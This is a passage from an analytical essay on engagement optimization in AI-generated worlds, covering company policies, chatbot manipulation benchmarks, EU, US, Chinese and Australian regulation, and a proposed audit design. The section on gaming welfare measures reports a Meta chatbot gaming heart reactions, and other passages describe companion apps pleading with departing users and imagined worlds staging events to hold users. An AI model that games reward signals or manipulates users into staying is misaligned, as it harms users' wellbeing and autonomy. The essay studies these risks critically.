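OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not aim to hold people's attention, and that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. But it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and it expects satisfied users to subscribe. In the example, measuring whether users did what they came for favors World A, while measuring return visits could favor either world. OpenAI published this before it adopted advertising.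 According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI and Google now carry advertisements in their generative AI products, while Anthropic does not.

Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about someone's well-being is engaging. This standard applies to the model's conduct and doesn't show which metrics the company uses to judge its products.

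In 2012, Google's YouTube began optimizing for viewing time as well as clicks, and it later added predicted answers to satisfaction surveys, Cunningham and colleagues report. Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, want AI developers to go further and train for long-term well-being, but their research proposal is not company policy.

Meta is the most open about wanting people to come back. It presents its interest surveys as a way to improve satisfaction, engagement and retention together, and says that more relevant recommendations encourage people to return more often. It doesn't say what it would do if these goals conflicted.

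Outsiders can test how products behave without relying on such statements. DarkBench, a set of 660 test prompts published in 2025, checks chatbots for six kinds of manipulative behavior, including flattery and posing as a friend to keep the user coming back. HumaneBench, from the same year, checks whether chatbots respect people's attention and long-term well-being. It tests each model with its default settings, then with instructions to put well-being first, and then with instructions to disregard it. The last test matters because the company that builds a product often writes the model's instructions, so if a model behaves well only by default, how it treats users depends on what that company tells it to do.

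The first published scores on both tests cover models that companies have since replaced, so they are a poor guide to current products. Both tests also score what a chatbot writes. They might detect a character in a generated world who makes the user feel guilty for leaving, but they would miss a world where a storm always starts just as the user is about to stop. A test for generated worlds would need to record what happens on the screen after people say they want to leave, as the study of companion apps did with farewells.

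### Can companies game welfare too?

Any measure of welfare becomes a proxy objective once a company trains a system on it. Meta's chatbot learned to collect heart reactions by saying goodbye, and a generated world could learn similar tricks. If the survey appeared at the end of each visit, the system could arrange a win for the player just before it or have a beloved character ask for a good rating.

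Companies can game the measure as well. Small differences in wording change the answers a lot, and workshop participants noted that a company could search for an innocent-sounding question that justifies a decision it has already made. Others said that people rarely give less than four out of five. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", but a company that wanted flattering results could keep a scale that makes high ratings easier to get.

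These problems are a reason to use some surveys only for checking, not for training. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a company could use its few answers to test whether engagement is a good guide for a particular product. If people are happier after longer sessions, maximizing minutes may be safe. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the product is probably valuable but too hard to leave. A system that never receives the answers as a reward has no direct incentive to distort them. The check would be stronger if the company surveyed a random sample of users the next day, after the excitement of a final win has faded, and if someone outside the company chose the questions.

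### Whose judgment counts?

Calling World B worse puts what users want on reflection ahead of what they want on impulse, and some people will object that this is paternalistic. The impulses are also the user's own, and the fun of following them may be worth something. People's plans can also be too strict, and someone who intended to study all evening may have needed the break.

Suppose we add the same amount of impulsive enjoyment, e, to every unit of time in both worlds in the example. Welfare becomes 2 × (0.5 + e) in World A and 10 × (e − 0.3) in World B, so it is higher in World B only if e is greater than 0.5. For that to happen, the impulsive enjoyment alone would have to be worth more than everything else the user could have done with the time. That may be true for a tired parent with half an hour to spare, but it probably isn't for a student who is missing sleep before an exam.

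The objection is strongest against rules that treat everything gripping as harmful. Often the features that make a world hard to leave also make it good. Removing all the suspense from a story, for example, would keep people from staying up too late to finish it, but would also leave them little reason to read it. Suppose the value of the first unit rises with the probability p that the user continues, so that v = 1 + 2p. The user then gains 0.5 when p = 0 and 1, the highest possible gain, when p = 0.5, but loses 2.2 when p = 0.9.

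Maximizing minutes also imposes a judgment on users, since it puts what they want in the moment ahead of what they planned. The least paternalistic alternative is to let users decide in advance how long to spend in a generated world, whether forty minutes or six hours, and hold them to that choice for the evening. Children and people who have already lost control are harder cases. They may need someone else to set the limit, and a company that profits from their time is poorly suited to do it.

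## Outside oversight: laws, audits and access to data

Several governments have begun to set limits, but most of their rules restrict a feature, an age group or hours of use, and still let companies train systems to hold attention. In engagement optimization, a company measures use, trains a system to predict what will increase it, lets the system select what the user sees next, and then repeats the process. A ban on autoplay removes one of the system's options. That may matter a lot for a video app, but a generated world has no queue of videos to play, and its system could change almost anything the user sees.

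### Europe's cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Union (EU) has come closest to challenging engagement optimization itself. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

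In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the Act. According to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026), it objected to features such as infinite scroll, which it said could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok's owner reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine would be around $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would fight them. In July the Commission also acted against Meta, as Euronews reported in *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026).

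A further preliminary finding against TikTok, on November 6, concerned its recommender system. The feed supplies more of whatever kind of video a user interacts with, and the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says this can do harm when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. A duty to assess risks depends heavily on how thoroughly the company examines them. TikTok had noticed some of these risks in its own assessments, but investigators found that it had neither analyzed them properly nor set up adequate safeguards.

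These findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, expects the latest one to affect other very large platforms with similar feeds. However, the DSA's platform rules cover services that spread users' material to the public, so they might apply to a gallery of users' worlds like the one Google has added, but probably not to a world that a model generates for one person.

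The EU's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors come closer to addressing what a system is optimized for. According to a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, they advise platforms to give more weight to what children say they want than to how they behave, and to turn off streaks and autoplay by default. Following the first recommendation would change the signal a system learns from, which banning a single feature cannot do.

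The EU's AI Act already covers generated worlds. Article 5 bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm, which under the Act's preamble includes harm that accumulates over time. But a regulator would have to show that a technique impaired people's ability to decide and that the harm was significant. That might be possible for a teenager who stopped going to school, but it would be much harder for a man who loses forty minutes an evening.

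### Two proposals with "addictive design" in the text

The Commission has since proposed two laws, neither of which is in force. They are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026).

*Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that the act, proposed in September, would bar social media and video-sharing platforms from using designs likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, such as endless feeds without meaningful breaks and rewards that children lose if they stay away. Other obligations would cover online games, AI companions and general chatbots, so a generated world would probably fall under at least one of these headings. Gaming platforms would come under the DSA's enforcement system and AI companions under the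 AI Act's, while national authorities would handle video games that are not platforms. A world with a quest and a conversational guide could therefore plausibly fall under more than one supervisor.

The proposal would also require the largest platforms to show that their services are safe. According to LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, they would have to submit compliance plans and have an independent auditor review new products, and the Commission would have 90 days to complete an investigation. Consumer and industry groups both object that checking everyone's age creates privacy risks.

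The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on November 11, would protect adults too. Its ban on manipulative interfaces would apply to every trader with an online interface, whatever its business model, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A generated world could be covered even without a gallery or millions of users. Most companies would have 12 months to comply after the law entered into force.

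Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". A company could therefore treat consumers unfairly just by keeping them in a session, even if they bought nothing. The proposal also bans repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. This might stop a companion app from pleading with users to stay each time they say goodbye, though perhaps not from hinting once that it has more to say.

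For addictive features, however, the main remedy is to let users turn them off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the advocacy group European Digital Rights, reports in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness, But Still Want Users To Do* that the Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone. It rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported action on addictive design, 58% wanted features to stay off unless the user chose them. These respondents already favored regulation, so they don't represent the public. The default matters a great deal, as Meta's figures on hidden "like" counts showed.

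A switch may help even people who can't stop, because they can turn a feature off in the morning that they could not resist at midnight. Most of the phone users who received a tool for limiting themselves used it, though with guidance from researchers.

The larger difficulty is that a generated world might have nothing to switch off. Autoplay can be switched off because it is a separate piece of software. But if a directing agent has learned from engagement data to start a storm just as people are about to leave, that behavior is spread through the model along with its storytelling abilities. The only effective switch would replace the agent with one trained without any reward for engagement.

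A leaked draft of the EU's Digital Fairness Act would bar companies from selling loot boxes or pay-to-win features to minors, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes, virtual currencies* (2026). These spending rules would not affect a generated world sold by subscription with nothing to buy inside.

### American feed laws and juries

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An early version would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging use, but legislators removed that part. The law exempts video game characters that can talk only about the game. Characters in a generated world might not qualify for this exemption,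 since users could steer the conversation to other subjects.

California and New York also passed laws on "addictive feeds" in 2024, which bar companies from using a minor's data to select posts for a feed unless a parent consents. This removes an important input to the loop. A federal appeals court declined to block most of California's law in September 2025. From January 2027, that law also requires companies to make a reasonable effort to determine who is a minor. But both laws define a feed as material that users create or share. A world made by the company's own model seems to fall outside that definition, even if the model adjusts the world to a child's reactions.

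Courts can also act without a new law. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. Both companies said they would appeal. Her lawyers focused on the apps' design instead of users' posts, because a federal law, Section 230, protects companies from most claims over what their users publish. That protection might be weaker for generated worlds, where the company's own model produces the material, but courts have barely addressed this question.

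Lawsuits of this kind can make a company reconsider its objective, which few regulations do. But they come late, because someone must first be hurt badly enough to sue and then persuade a jury that the product was responsible. A small loss spread across millions of people is therefore unlikely to reach a courtroom.

### Hours in China and ages in Australia

China already limits minors' gaming hours, though the available play logs were not enough to tell whether the limits worked. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The rules would bar providers from making dependence a design goal, require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and prohibit companion services from obstructing people who want to leave.

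This is one of the few rules that address what a system is for, but companies could easily evade it if inspectors looked only at stated goals. A company can reward a model for the minutes users spend, and make some of them dependent as a result, without ever listing dependence as an aim.

Since December 2025, Australia has required social media companies to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. The law exempts services used mainly for games. LaCasse, citing the country's online safety regulator, reports that teenagers have found fairly easy ways around the law.

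| Rule | Would it reach a generated world? | What a company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Perhaps its gallery | Train the world itself to hold attention |
| AI Act, Article 5 (EU) | Yes | Cause losses too small or too hard to prove |
| KIDS Act (EU, proposed) | Probably, as a game or AI companion | Optimize for adults |
| Digital Fairness Act (EU, proposed) | Yes | Leave addictive features on by default |
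| SB 243 (California) | If its characters act as companions | Reward them for longer conversations |
| Feed laws (California, New York) | Perhaps its gallery | Tune each world to the child inside it |
| Rules on human-like AI (China, 2025 draft) | If its characters interact emotionally | Optimize the scenery and events |
| Gaming hours (China) | If it counts as an online game | Make the permitted hour as gripping as possible |
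| Minimum age (Australia) | Probably not, if people use it alone | Optimize for users of any age |
| Negligence suits (US) | Possibly | Keep the design if damages cost less than it earns |

### An audit that could detect capture

None of these rules requires a company to run an experiment to test whether its optimization leaves users worse off. I would want an audit in which the company randomly assigns new users to its standard product or a plain version for a year. In the plain version, no component learns from time spent, return visits or predictions of who is about to quit. This includes the agent that directs events and the systems that rank the gallery and time notifications. Image quality, price and session limits are the same in both versions.

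Besides logging hours, researchers have to ask people, the next day, how long they would have chosen to spend. If h is the average time spent and r is the time people say they would have chosen, then

capture ≈ (h<sub>standard</sub> − r<sub>standard</sub>) − (h<sub>plain</sub> − r<sub>plain</sub>)

Suppose users of the standard version average 90 minutes a day and users of the plain version average 65, but both groups would have chosen 60. The standard version's users go over their chosen time by 30 minutes and the plain version's users by 5, so capture is the difference, 25 minutes a day. If both groups would have chosen all the time they spent, capture is zero, and people use the standard version longer because they like it more.

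The answers could mislead, because a system that changes people's habits may also change what they say they would choose. The audit therefore needs outcomes that depend less on opinion, such as sleep and impairment at school, work or home. Researchers should measure impairment at the start and every few months, and follow people who already have gaming disorder to see whether they recover more slowly with the standard version. They should also record time in other games, because people may switch between games without playing more overall.

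The plain version may also be a worse product, because training on engagement removes some things that annoy people, as it did at Chai. A third group could receive a version trained on next-day satisfaction instead. If these users enjoyed themselves as much as the standard group and felt less regret, the company would have a practical alternative.

Studies need to report results for the heaviest users separately, because an average can hide serious harm to a few people. If 3% of users lost one standard deviation (SD) of well-being, the average would fall by 0.03 SD, and a study would need about 17,400 users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. But suppose everyone affected was among the heaviest tenth of users. The average loss within that tenth would be 0.3 SD, and a study could detect it with about 170 heavy users per group, which would mean recruiting about 1,700 users per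 group. If only half of those affected were in the heaviest tenth, the study would need to recruit about 7,000 per group.

Researchers have to identify these people from what they did before being assigned a version, rather than from how much they play during the experiment. The standard version may turn moderate players into heavy ones, so the heaviest users of the two versions would no longer be comparable.

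### Who could run it

Companies are well equipped to run such an experiment, but they have a stake in the result. An outside auditor should set the questions, the definition of a heavy user and the method of analysis before anyone sees data. The KIDS Act's independent auditor could do this if the final law let it demand experiments as well as read company documents, which would show only what the company already knows.

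Under the DSA, approved academic researchers can request internal data from very large platforms to study the risks those platforms create. But records of what happened under one version of a product don't show what would have happened under another. To compare versions, researchers need the company to assign people to them, or at least to disclose which version each consenting user received.

The Open Play project has shown that the rest is feasible. Ballou and colleagues signed data-sharing agreements with Nintendo and Microsoft. Nintendo players gave the researchers an identifier from a QR code, which the company used to find their records, while Xbox players gave consent through their own accounts. For Steam, the team built a web app that collected hourly totals for each game and required no agreement with the company. The agreements forbade Nintendo and Microsoft to link survey answers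 to their own records, so players could report a problem without the company learning of it.

The console data covered up to 42 months, most of it from before the surveys. An audit with similar access could identify heavy gamers using years of play records from before they entered a generated world.

The project also shows how much researchers depend on a company's goodwill. Microsoft replaced game titles with random codes, so researchers can't connect an Xbox player's symptoms to the design of a particular game. Of the people who completed surveys, only 174 had Xbox records and 547 had Nintendo records. Volunteers who link an account for a small payment are enough to study ordinary play, but an audit of the heaviest tenth of players would need the company to invite a random sample of its users. A regulator could require such invitations without seeing any individual's records.

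### Acting before anyone has shown harm

Khraishi and colleagues call for strong government oversight of real-time personalized AI without waiting for such an audit. They want this oversight modeled on existing controls on addictive substances, particularly for minors. They also want developers to set design guidelines and work with public health experts. Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center (2025) makes a related public health argument that AI worsens addictive design by adapting in real time to each user's vulnerabilities.

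Governments control alcohol and tobacco with age limits, licenses, taxes, advertising rules and warnings, and some of these would suit AI-generated worlds better than others. An age limit needs only a way to check ages, though those checks cause problems. A tax or cap on minutes would assume that more time means more harm, but judging by the play logs, hours are a poor guide to harm. A license makes more sense to me, because the danger would lie in what the company optimizes for, and an inspector could examine that before millions of people used the product.

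There is a serious case against acting now. Tobacco controls rest on decades of evidence of disease, while nobody has yet shown that a generated world has harmed anyone. Researchers predicted similar harms from virtual reality, but its users seem to have about as many problems as other gamers. Restrictions can also harm people. In Japan, people who won a lottery for the right to buy a console felt better than those who lost, and a ban would have denied the winners that benefit.

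American courts are likely to require evidence of harm. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors, partly because the state had only correlational evidence and could not show that the games caused harm. A law restricting generated worlds for what they depict or how absorbing they are could face the same objection.

Apple, Google and TikTok also told the Commission that existing rules are sufficient, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) warned that a general duty of "fairness by design" would be vague and that reversing the burden of proof would make companies excessively cautious. The claim that existing rules are sufficient is weak, at least for generated worlds, because the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces applies only to online platforms.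 DIGITALEUROPE's objection is stronger, because no company can prove that its product never hurts anyone. A law that required such proof would either ban every product or have no effect.

A regulator could set a limit instead. Suppose gaming impairs the lives of 3% of people who use the plain version, and the company must show that its standard version raises this by no more than one percentage point. If the two versions were equally safe, a trial with about 3,600 people per group would have an 80% chance of showing that any increase is within the limit. Google could easily run a trial that size, but a studio with 2,000 customers couldn't, so the requirement should apply only to companies with more than a certain number of users.

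A lack of evidence of harm is also less reassuring when the companies that could collect the evidence have not done so. This justifies requiring the audit early, though I don't think it justifies treating generated worlds like heroin. The audit takes nothing away from adults who enjoy the product and costs a large company little. Waiting would make the effects of the optimization harder to measure. An auditor could still switch it off for some users five years from now, but by then those users, and the friends they might otherwise have spent the evening with, would already have formed their habits.
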